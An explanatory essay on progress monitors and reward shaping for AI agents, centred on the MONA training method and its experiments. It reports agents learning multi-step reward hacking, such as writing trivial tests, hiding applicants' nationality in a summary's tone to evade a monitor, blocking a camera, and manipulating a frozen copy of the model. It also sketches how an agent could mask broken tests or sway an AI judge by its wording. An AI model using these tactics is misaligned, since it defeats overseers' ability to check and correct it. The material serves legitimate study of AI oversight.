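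Dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached, are a different problem. In some of them even the simplified task has no solution, so h⁺ is infinite and the monitor correctly vetoes the step. This can happen when a planetary rover collects a unique soil sample and then can't reach the lander to report it. In the delivery domain with limited fuel, the truck in the simplified task never runs out, so h⁺ may stay finite after the real truck has burned fuel it needed. The monitor can then approve a step that makes the goal unreachable, and lowering the tolerance doesn't help if the score never fell.

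A designer would like to know in advance whether a measure has valleys. Hoffmann describes a first attempt to detect them automatically as not very successful, and *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2014) returns to the problem using causal graphs, which record how the parts of a task depend on one another. Both methods need a complete formal description of what every action does, which nobody has for a web application with forty files and an abandoned date library.

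### How much loss to allow

If the measure has valleys, the designer can raise the tolerance, but it has no natural value. A tolerance of 1 is enough for the subgoal count in the rebuilding problem. The first library edit reduces the number of passing tests by 60, so it needs a tolerance of d = 60. A monitor with that tolerance would also approve four consecutive edits that take the project from 200 passing tests to 140, 80, 20 and 0. It compares the result of each edit only with the state just before it, so losses can accumulate without any edit breaking the rule.

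The alternative is to limit the total loss. The monitor keeps the best score so far and approves an action if the new score is no more than L below it. Both rules are familiar from optimization, where a search program that accepts only improvements gets stuck in local optima. *Deterministic Annealing* describes *threshold accepting*, which allows a new solution to be a fixed amount worse than the current one, and *record-to-record travel*, which allows it to be a fixed amount worse than the best solution found so far, the record.

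The analogy is limited because an optimization program tries out candidate solutions inside a computer, so it can still return the best one it found even if later ones are much worse. An agent that has changed something in the world can return to its best state only if the changes are reversible or somebody saved a copy.

Some plans need a generous limit on the total rise in h⁺ and others on the rise per step, as two more of Hoffmann's examples show when numbers are added. In one, a robot arm must move a tower of ten blocks onto an eleventh, keeping their order, so it has to take the whole tower apart. As it lays nine blocks on the table, h⁺ climbs from 11 to 20, one point at a time. In the other, a truck at a depot has loaded parcels for two towns. A one-way road leads from the depot to each town, and the only route between the towns is ten roads long. In the simplified problem, the truck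 never stops being at the depot, so it can drive to both towns from there, and h⁺ is 4. Once the real truck has driven to either town, h⁺ is 12.

| Plan and measure | Scores | Smallest d that works | Smallest L that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding problem, subgoals | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Library, passing tests | 200, 140, then up to 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Korf's twelve moves in the Eight Puzzle, pieces in place | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 |
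| Tower of ten blocks, −h⁺ | −11, falling to −20, then up to 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Truck with one-way roads, −h⁺ | −4, −12, then up to 0 | 8 | 8 |

A monitor that limits the loss in score to 1 per step lets the robot take the tower apart but stops the truck. A monitor that limits the total loss to 8 lets the truck go but stops the robot one block before it finishes dismantling the tower. In both cases, the scores at the moment of the veto don't show that the plan was sound.

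Loosening either limit also allows losses that the agent never reverses. With a total limit of 60 tests, an agent can break 60 tests and stop there without triggering a veto. Neither rule sets a deadline for repairing the loss. A designer could add one, but the monitor would then have to judge several steps together instead of one at a time.

### Adding up progress instead of vetoing on it

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, uses progress scores in another way. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the program may take a long time to find it by chance. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

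Shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture on the main theorem in this area, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point, collecting a reward each time it moved toward the goal.

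The repair, due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to charge for each retreat exactly what the designer pays for the corresponding advance. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, each intermediate potential enters twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Those terms cancel. After T steps, the extra reward adds up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which depends on where the run started and ended but not on the states in between.

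With γ = 1 and the subgoal count as the potential, the rebuilding plan receives rewards of −1, +1 and +1. These total 1, the difference between the final and initial counts. In the Sussman anomaly, the best plan receives 0, +1 and +1, and STRIPS's plan receives 0, +1, −1, +1 and +1. Both total 2, so a designer who wants the agent to prefer the shorter plan has to add something else, such as a small penalty for every move.

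The theorem is that shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Klassen's proof uses the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Shaping reduces the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep the same ranking. (End states need a fixed potential, usually zero, or the agent might prefer one ending to another for the bonus.) Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other form of extra reward may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the task.

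When γ = 1, F is the change in score, which the monitor compares with −d. The learning program adds these changes up, so the +1 for putting B on C offsets the −1 for lifting A. The monitor tests each change separately, so it approves a plan only if the plan's worst single step is within the tolerance. If it vetoes that step, the plan never reaches the later gain that would have justified the loss.

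For the same reason, errors in Φ matter less when the changes in score are added up. If Φ is ten points too low for an intermediate state, the agent loses ten points on arriving and regains them on leaving. Under the veto rule, the same error can block a step that caused no real loss of progress.

A bad potential can still slow learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the benefit of shaping depends on the program's initial values and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the whole potential up or down can increase that benefit. So a program that has not yet received the later reward that offsets the penalty for a backward step may be slow to try the step, even though the theorem guarantees that it is still part of the best policy. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the task's optimal value function, which gives the reward obtainable from each state under the best policy.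 This function is another form of the true goal distance and is just as hard to compute.

Scoring losses accurately makes a progress measure more useful for reward shaping but less suitable for a veto rule. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a model to score progress in robot tasks and use its scores as a potential. A common earlier method labels successful demonstrations by elapsed time, which can teach a model that progress always rises, even when the robot has just dropped a cup. Nie and colleagues add comparisons from real runs, including successful ones in which the robot lost progress and recovered. The model learns to score the dropped cup lower than the moments before the drop and after the recovery. Across 40 simulated tasks, this shaping raised average success by 18.16 percentage points over training on the task reward alone. But if the same model were used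 for the veto rule, a zero-tolerance monitor would block deliberate retreats more often as the model got better at scoring them as losses.

### A sum that still charges for detours

Some methods that add up progress do not let the losses cancel. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf AI model to judge how far an agent has come. For each task, a model first turns one successful run into an ordered list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. The judge then places the agent's current situation on this scale, under instructions to credit only what the agent has already achieved. A value function, by contrast, estimates what the agent can still achieve, so it could give a high score to an agent that has just taken a tower apart for good reason.

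Zhao and colleagues compute the change in this score at each step, as in potential-based shaping, but when they add up the changes, they shrink later ones by an extra factor r per step, with r between 0 and 1. The intermediate scores cancel when r = 1 but not when r is strictly between 0 and 1. This is intentional, because the method is meant to favor runs that make progress early and keep it.

Their worked case, with γ = 1, compares two continuations of a run. In one, the next three scores are 1, 1, 1. In the other, they are 1, 0, 1, so the agent loses everything it has achieved and gets it back one step later. The action at the start of the run then receives

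(1 − r)(1 + r·1) + r² = 1 in the steady run, and

(1 − r)(1 + r·0) + r² = 1 − r + r² in the run with the loss.

The difference is r(1 − r). It peaks at 0.25 when r is one half, and is 0.0475 at r = 0.95, the value used in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It is zero at r = 1, where losses cancel, and at r = 0, where an action gets credit only for its immediate result and so is not penalized for a loss one step later.

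That penalty applies to the action *before* the loss. The same formula gives the penalty for the backward step itself, which is 1 − r times the loss when the next step recovers it. At r = 0 the penalty is the whole loss, so the learner uses the same number as the monitor. At r = 0.95 it is 5 percent of the loss.

Slower repairs increase the penalty on the first edit, even when the end result is the same. Suppose the forty repairs in the library case restored the sixty tests evenly, one repair per step. With r = 0.95 and γ = 1, the discounted gains from those repairs would offset about 41 percent of the loss, leaving the other 59 percent counted against the first edit. The return also includes a reward for finishing the task, so this penalty alone doesn't determine whether the agent learns to make the edit.

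Zhao and colleagues trained three small language models on simulated household tasks and science experiments. In all six combinations, their method raised the success rate by 3.13 to 8.33 percentage points over training on final outcomes alone. They report results by environment, not by whether a task forces the agent to undo something, so the experiments don't show how the penalty affects plans that must go backward. They also say their method lacks the guarantee of classical shaping.

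The judge in those training runs matched situations to the correct milestone 86.67 percent of the time in the household tasks and 70 percent in the science tasks. Training can evidently tolerate error rates that high. A zero-tolerance monitor would have more trouble, because it would veto a good step whenever the judge placed the result one milestone too low.

### Multiplying step scores

When a system scores a plan by multiplying its step scores, as some checkers of mathematical solutions do, a later gain can't make up for any of an earlier loss.

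*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) explains that a product of step scores is the right choice when one wrong step ruins the result, as in a mathematical proof. In a process of 100 steps, each independently correct with probability 0.99, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A system trained to maximize the sum of step scores in such a task learns to produce chains that are mostly correct but worthless.

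Multiplying those scores is appropriate because they measure validity, so a valid backward step would score close to 1 and barely lower the product. If the scores measure progress instead, multiplying them penalizes a plan for a temporary loss, even when the step is valid. Suppose a judge gives the first library edit 0.3, because it breaks sixty tests, and each of the forty repairs 0.99. The sum is 39.9 out of a possible 41, but the product is about 0.20, and it would be only 0.3 even if every repair scored 1.

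Emadi also notes that a step in a proof can look irregular but be valid in context, and that some components can't be tested until they are assembled. In such cases, validity is a property of the whole sequence, so no score for a single step captures it.

A chain of approval decisions works like a product in which every score is 0 or 1, since one veto stops the plan. Emadi's arithmetic therefore applies to monitors too. If a monitor wrongly vetoed one safe step in a hundred, independently each time, and the agent could not recover from a veto, only about 37 percent of safe 100-step plans would finish.

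### What the agent does next

Most agents can still act after a veto, and the best outcome is a longer route without losses. In the library case, the agent could copy the old library's source code into the project under a new name and point the forty files at the copy, one at a time. It could then change the line that lists the required libraries, convert the forty files to the new library one at a time, and delete the copy. This would take 83 edits instead of 41, but all 200 tests would pass after each one.

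Such a route isn't always available, and an instruction not to work around a veto would rule it out. Also, if the agent stopped halfway, a monitor that counts passing tests would not detect the problem. After 42 edits, the project lists the new library and every test passes, but the application still runs on the abandoned code, which is now inside the project, where no outside maintainer would fix it.

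The agent may also stall. It can halt and report the veto, which at least alerts somebody to the problem. It can also keep taking actions that lead nowhere, like the robot arm that stacks C on B and picks it up again, while the log shows that every action was approved.

Finally, the agent can present the backward step as a forward one. If the monitor is a language model, wording may be enough. Zhao and colleagues' judge may read the agent's intermediate reasoning, so an agent could influence its score through what it writes about its work. If the monitor counts passing tests, the agent could add sixty trivial tests in the same edit that breaks sixty real ones. It could also submit all forty-one edits as a single patch, which is honest. The monitor approves both because the count stays at 200.

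## Training an agent on approval of single steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of a whole run, so an agent can learn to take a backward step that later gains make up for. It can learn to cheat in the same way. Disabling a sensor early in a run may earn nothing at the time, but if it makes later rewards easier to collect, training reinforces it just as it would a backward step that helps with the task.

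Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*) to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Training reinforces each action only for the score it earns at that step. That score includes an approval reward, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, which replaces the later rewards.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. It does not address undesired single actions, such as a chatbot's flattering answer.

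### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

where r is the reward that the environment pays for an action. Under MONA, it maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the approval reward. The overseer may take a long time over A, and may listen to the agent's reasons, but must not base it on what actually happened after the action.

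The rebuilding problem, in which block A has to come off B and go back on later, shows how training on single-step approval handles a backward step. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for the finished tower and subtracts 0.01 for every move. The overseer knows the shortest plan from every position and sets the approval for a move to the total reward the agent can still get after it. The agent has three legal first moves.

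| First move | Subgoals that hold afterwards | Moves still needed | Approval | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to the table | 0 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A onto C | 0 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| C onto A | 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The agent learns to put A on the table, even though this undoes the only subgoal already met and training never rewards the move for leading to the finished tower. It learns the move because the overseer looks ahead and approves it. Under MONA, a backward step earns approval whenever the overseer understands its purpose.

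A cheat that takes several steps usually does worse, because its first step tends to look odd or pointless to the overseer and so earns little approval. The reward which that step makes possible later no longer counts toward it. The overseer can fail to recognize the cheat and still give the step little approval, as long as they see no particular reason for it.

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, which shows which quantities in a task affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of influence runs from its action through that quantity to a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they end at the present reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to control anything later. It still has an incentive to make its present action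 look better to the overseer than it is.

Removing the incentive for a behavior doesn't guarantee that the behavior never occurs. Each step of a cheat might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might have picked up goals that its developers didn't intend.

### What good approval guarantees

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well a MONA agent can perform. In both, the approval for an action is the value of the state it leads to, meaning the total reward some policy would collect from there.

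The first result uses the best possible policy. Write V\*(s) for the most total reward that anyone can expect from state s.

1. Taking action a and then acting as well as possible yields r(s, a) + V\*(s′), where s′ is the next state. V\*(s) is the highest such total over all actions.
2. If A(s, a) = V\*(s′), this total is exactly the score that the MONA agent maximizes, so the agent picks an action that achieves V\*(s).
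3. The action therefore loses nothing, and the same holds in the next state and every one after it. By the end, the agent has collected V\*(s) in full, so its policy is optimal.

Where outcomes are partly random, expected values replace the totals. The approval here is the optimal value function, which is the ideal potential for reward shaping but is hard to compute.

The theorem shows that one-step training doesn't have to make an agent weak, but it doesn't show that an agent can be both optimal and safe. "Optimal" means earning the most reward from the environment, even if that reward is flawed. If cheating earns the most reward, the optimal policy cheats, and the ideal approval rewards every step of the cheat.

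The second result replaces the best policy with an expert's policy, which may be far from perfect. V(s) is now the total reward the expert would collect starting from s.

1. The expert's own action in state s scores r(s, a) + V(s′), which equals V(s).
2. The agent picks the action with the highest score, so its action scores at least V(s). Taking that action and then handing over to the expert is at least as good as letting the expert do everything.
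3. By the same reasoning, the agent can also choose the next action before handing over without lowering the expected total, and then the one after that. If it never hands over, it still expects at least V(s).

A MONA agent can therefore do better than a perfect imitation of the expert. In the library case, suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a finished migration and subtracts 0.001 per edit. The expert never breaks tests on purpose, so starting from scratch they would take the 83-edit detour through a copy of the old library, which scores 0.917. But if they were given a project with the new library already installed and sixty tests failing, they would repair the forty files, which scores 0.960. Changing the library first adds one edit, for a total of 0.959, so the agent learns to take a backward step that the expert would never take.

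Now suppose the expert always responds to sixty failures by undoing the last edit. From the broken state, the expert would need one edit to go back and 83 more to finish, so changing the library scores only 0.915 and the agent takes the detour. The plan is equally good in both cases, but this expert would not know how to continue after the failures. This kind of approval can therefore miss a plan that needs two unfamiliar steps in a row.

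### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they built to allow multi-step cheating. In the first, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on what share of those tests it passed. The team prompted the first model to be a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. They trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

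With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, then simple code that passed them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA agent received the same scores, except that the score for the code didn't count toward the reward for writing the tests. It earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both agents tried the trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

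It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote *good* tests, since trivial ones are also correct. Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who worked on MONA, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought the scoring model probably also favored thorough tests, though it was told to judge correctness, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA only removed the reason to write bad tests, so the agent must have written good ones either because the scoring model favored them or because it already tended to.

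In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The task was designed so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. However, a monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

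Ordinary training produced an agent that scored well above this and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for the English applicant described the finances more doubtfully than the one for the Welsh applicant. When the team switched only the nationality on applications, this agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the switch didn't change its reward.

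Neither task requires a backward step, and the "approval" in both was a narrow score for the tests or the summary. The results are evidence about the effect of cutting off later rewards, because that was the only difference between the two training methods.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses more far-sighted approval. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent gets more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

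The team first used a corrected reward, which the agent never received, to compute a policy that pushes in a single box. That policy's value function served as the approval. Blocking the camera earned the agent little approval, because the single-box policy would not have gone on to exploit the blocked camera. But an agent standing between a box and the hole would earn approval for walking away from the hole to get behind the box, which is a backward step when progress is measured by distance to the hole.

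The team also varied the *optimization horizon*, which is how many steps of reward the agent takes into account, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (the whole run). With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only when it started in positions where this took few steps, and eventually from almost every starting position. When blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons were still safe. A designer who doesn't know what the cheat is can't know how many steps it takes, so would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

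Another test started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behavior. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

A longer horizon usually improves performance, but not always. In one of the team's examples, an agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. With a horizon of one step, it takes the first path, which is worth 91 in total. With a horizon of two, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which is worth −91. With a horizon of three, it returns to the first. The two-step agent makes the wrong choice because it counts the first path's loss of 10 but not the gain of 100 that follows.

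### Random errors and one-sided errors

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox. With noisier approval, the one-step agent failed the task more often. A longer horizon made up for this, but too long a horizon brought the camera trick back. Even with a lot of noise, a range of horizons produced the intended behavior. Lindner told Filan that this range was roughly 5 to 15 steps. Very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval, though without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

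Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but called random noise fairly benign and thought systematic bias could be a bigger problem. An overseer who judges by visible progress has such a bias, because their errors always count against backward steps.

In the rebuilding problem, a small bias is enough to make the agent fail. Suppose the overseer knows the correct values but subtracts 0.03 whenever a move undoes a subgoal. Putting A on the table then scores 0.94 instead of 0.97, and moving A onto C scores 0.93. Putting C on A undoes nothing and still scores 0.95, so the agent learns to do that. Its only legal move afterwards is to take C off again, which returns it to the start, so it repeats the two moves until the run ends. Random errors of the same size would sometimes give the right move the highest score.

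Lindner hopes people will correct such biases when somebody points them out, for example when an agent shows that a different choice would have turned out better. If they don't, the method has a problem that reducing the noise wouldn't fix.

### Six ways to build the approval

An overseer can base an approval score on anything from private judgment to observed outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the score, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table adds what each would require to reward a backward step.

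| How the overseer sets the approval | When a backward step earns it | How reward hacking can return |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | They could carry out the repair | Hardly at all, beyond single steps |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | They understand how the agent could repair the loss | The first step of a cheat looks useful to them |
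| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor expects success | The predictor foresees a high reward but not that a cheat produces it |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the resulting reward | Their own attempt succeeds | The agent nudges them into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent's attempt succeeds there | Any cheat that works in the simulator |
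| Lets the agent finish for real | The agent's attempt succeeds | As in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expects the second construction to suit most cases. The first requires an overseer who could complete the whole plan, but people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have invented or carried out.

The fourth failed when Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of it on the loan applications, though it looks reasonable because someone other than the agent finishes the task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned again to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The copy had no training in decoding such hints, but a favorable summary made it more likely to accept the loan. So although one-step training had removed the agent's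 incentive to cooperate with its later self, the new approval rewarded it for manipulating the copy.

Filan describes the dangerous overseer as one with an intermediate amount of knowledge, who foresees that a step leads to high reward but not how the reward comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step, and neither will one who also foresees the cheating behind it. Lindner expects such partial foresight to be uncommon when a person thinks the plan through, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, whose traders only need to guess the outcome.

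This makes backward steps hard to judge. The surest way to find out whether a loss is temporary is to let the agent continue, but basing approval on the result brings back reward hacking. An overseer who uses only the first two constructions has to understand in advance how the agent will repair the loss.

### Move 37 and the cost in capability

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game baffled experts, who only later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer could have foreseen its value. MONA deliberately gives up plans that people can't follow, including excellent ones, in order to avoid the harmful ones among them.

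Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks move 37 is a weaker example than it seems. Experts wouldn't have proposed the move, but they didn't dismiss it once they saw it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Some opening moves that Go programs have since introduced look bad until a person plays out about ten more moves, in a game of around 200. A strong amateur would probably have given move 37 a low score, but a top professional, or a group of professionals debating it, might not have.

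Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from the value function of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur. The second theorem implies that a perfectly trained agent would play at least as well as the amateur, but it doesn't show how much better. Lindner liked the idea and expected such a program to become clearly superhuman if the approval was good enough, because people are better at evaluating moves than at inventing them. Similarly, Lindner often recognizes a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of.

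The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) is much more pessimistic in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which discusses the same idea under an older name. He accepts that it removes the incentive it targets. But he expects the loss of capability to be "super high" once AI systems are good at figuring things out for themselves, and doubts that an agent trained this way could do much of significance.

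The argument starts from the agent's goal, which is to propose whichever next step would look best to the overseer, rather than to advance the project. The overseer therefore needs to do more than confirm that a good step is good. They must be able to pick the useful step out of a thousand or a million similar-looking proposals.

Judging a single step often takes context that the overseer lacks. Byrnes imagines an AI system designing an airplane that proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To judge whether the question matters, the overseer would need to know the design in detail, and might end up redoing much of the AI's work. Backward steps are especially prone to this problem. Suppose the coding agent has converted eleven files and discovers in the twelfth that the new library handles time zones differently, so all eleven conversions are wrong. An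 overseer who doesn't know about the discovery sees only that the agent wants to undo its work on eleven files that seemed finished.

Steps meant to gather information raise another difficulty. In Byrnes's example, an AI system says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The value of the purchase depends on whether the system really is unsure, which the overseer can't check. Training rewards requests that seem likely to resolve the system's confusion, whether or not they actually would.

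Byrnes also uses move 37 as an example of a good action taken for reasons that people can't follow. More thorough reviews with help from AI would reduce this loss, but Byrnes doesn't expect them to eliminate it. Byrnes also says there might have been no loss, or even a gain, for the AI systems of 2023, and ends the essay worried that its objections may have good answers.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, confirmed in the comments on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues that Byrnes had described the same idea. Shah didn't answer the objections there one by one, but discussed an example that is relevant to them. In it, an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on "Menu" by mistake, and the overseer approves the click. The agent should then go back, and the overseer should approve that too. The labeling rule that Uesato and colleagues used for mathematics would have marked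 such a repair as incorrect.

The overseer in Shah's example can see the earlier steps, which partly answers the objection about missing context. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens, but nothing later. An agent trained this way might sometimes waste clicks but still complete its tasks. Shah took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

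Another commenter proposed that AI debaters argue over which of two next steps is better until a human rater is convinced. A debater could defend a backward step, for instance by pointing out that it is wrong in itself but brings the agent closer to the answer. However, raters would also mark down leaps they can't follow, even correct ones, so they would reject a move like AlphaGo's.

Larger steps could also help. Lindner told Filan that a designer might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the final result. An hour is far longer than a single edit, so if the agent breaks and repairs the tests within that hour, the overseer never has to judge the broken tests separately. Lindner would make steps as large as possible without letting the agent cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that nobody could undo. But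 larger steps are harder to evaluate and give the agent more opportunity to cheat within a step.

The objection about missing context therefore seems weaker when the overseer can read the whole record. But reading it takes time, and Lindner expects approval to be expensive to produce. None of these replies solves the problem with the laser standard. An agent can explain why it needs the document, but training also rewards convincing false explanations.

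The experiments don't settle how much performance an agent loses when it is trained this way. MONA produced better programs than ordinary training in the coding task, but the team had chosen a task that rewarded cheating. A commenter asked for results on tasks that hadn't been chosen for that reason, and Shah agreed that they would be useful. In early 2025, the developers advised against using MONA on existing systems because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

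### Approval from a trained model

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which nobody would have in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with two trained classifiers. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to the intended behavior, the other estimates the probability that it belongs to the cheat, and the approval is the difference between the two.

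| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The last row comes from Heath's own pilot runs. The agent with learned approval didn't cheat, but it also seldom did its intended task, so its zero for cheating is weak evidence of safety. It may have been too incompetent to block a camera and push in two boxes.

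The numbers also don't show that learned approval is poor. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. Training the agent for a million steps with the same classifiers would show whether it learns the task and whether it also learns the cheat. The design would still be a limited test of MONA, because the second classifier has to learn what cheating looks like, and MONA was meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognize cheating.

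## How people and trained models judge backward steps

An overseer who scores single steps, as in MONA, can reward a backward step only if they see what it is for. A judge must therefore distinguish a *necessary reversal*, a loss the plan needs, such as lifting block A in the rebuilding problem, from an *accidental regression*, a loss it doesn't need, such as a dropped cup or a false line in a derivation. The judge should mark down only accidental regressions. Almost all the evidence on trained judges concerns accidental regressions. The experiments on people involve a necessary reversal, but the participants were solving puzzles, not approving anyone's moves.

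### People at a river crossing

In the hobbits-and-orcs puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs have to cross a river. The boat holds two and needs at least one to row it, and orcs may never outnumber hobbits on a bank that has any hobbits. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. The number of travelers on the far bank, at the start and after each crossing, is 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6.

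The number of travelers across the river falls on every return trip because somebody has to row the boat back. It falls by one on four of the five return trips, but on the sixth crossing a hobbit and an orc both go back, and it falls from 4 to 2. Every solution includes this move. The only other legal move at that point is to undo the previous crossing, which also takes two travelers back. A step monitor that allowed the number to fall by one would approve the first five crossings and then reject both available moves.

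Thomas's *An Analysis of Behavior in the Hobbits-Orcs Problem* (1974) and Greeno's *Hobbits and Orcs* (1974) reported that solvers had particular trouble at this point. Only two moves are available there, so a wide choice can't be the reason. *A Process Model for Missionaries-Cannibals and Other River-Crossing Problems* (Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, 1977) explained behavior on such puzzles with a simulation that looks one move ahead. The simulated solver prefers positions with more travelers across and tries to avoid positions it remembers visiting.

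That account fits a solver who hesitates because every option looks like a loss. It doesn't quite explain why anyone would undo the last crossing instead of going on, because the traveler count is 2 either way. A solver who has lost track of earlier positions might undo the crossing, so some of the difficulty could come from forgetting.

The size of a step also matters here. If someone counted the travelers on the far bank only when the boat was back at the starting bank, the scores would be 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, and then 6 after the last crossing, so they would never fall. The sixth crossing looks like a retreat only to a judge who scores each crossing separately.

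MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2001), in *Information Processing and Insight*, gave a progress-monitoring account of the nine-dot problem, which asks for four connected straight lines through a three-by-three grid of dots. In their account, a solver compares the number of dots a line would cover with the number needed, which is the dots left divided by the lines left. If the solver stays inside the square, the first line covers three dots, more than the 2.25 needed. The second and third lines each cover the two needed. Only the fourth line falls short, because it can cover just one of the two remaining dots.

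The correct solution, in which two of the lines run past the edge of the square, also covers three, two and two new dots with its first three lines, so the failed and successful attempts score the same until the last line. Neither includes a backward step. The nine-dot problem therefore illustrates how steady progress can give a solver no reason to leave a plan that can't work. It isn't evidence that people reject reversals.

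It is unclear how much of this applies to approval. A solver has to think of the sixth crossing, while an approver would only have to recognize that it is sound when someone else proposed it. Lindner's remark that people evaluate moves better than they invent them suggests that approvers would do better. But an approver can refuse the retreat and move on, while a solver who has run out of options has to reconsider it. Users of coding agents do approve single actions, but many came to click through the prompts, so their approvals are little evidence of how they would judge a retreat they had looked at.

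### Repaired mistakes in written reasoning

Many process reward models, like the one Uesato and colleagues trained, learn from labels that give no credit after the first mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) express the assumption behind these labels as a formula in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Let y be 1 if the solution so far contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Then y after step t + 1 is at least as large as y after step t, so a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong whatever the solver writes next. Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main analysis, and the assumption is harmless for a solver that never revises earlier steps. But current reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it.

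Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how often three published reward models classified correct solutions as correct. They used two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. Every step was correct in the first set, while each solution in the second included a mistake that the solver later repaired.

| Reward model | No mistakes on the way | A mistake, later repaired |
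|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

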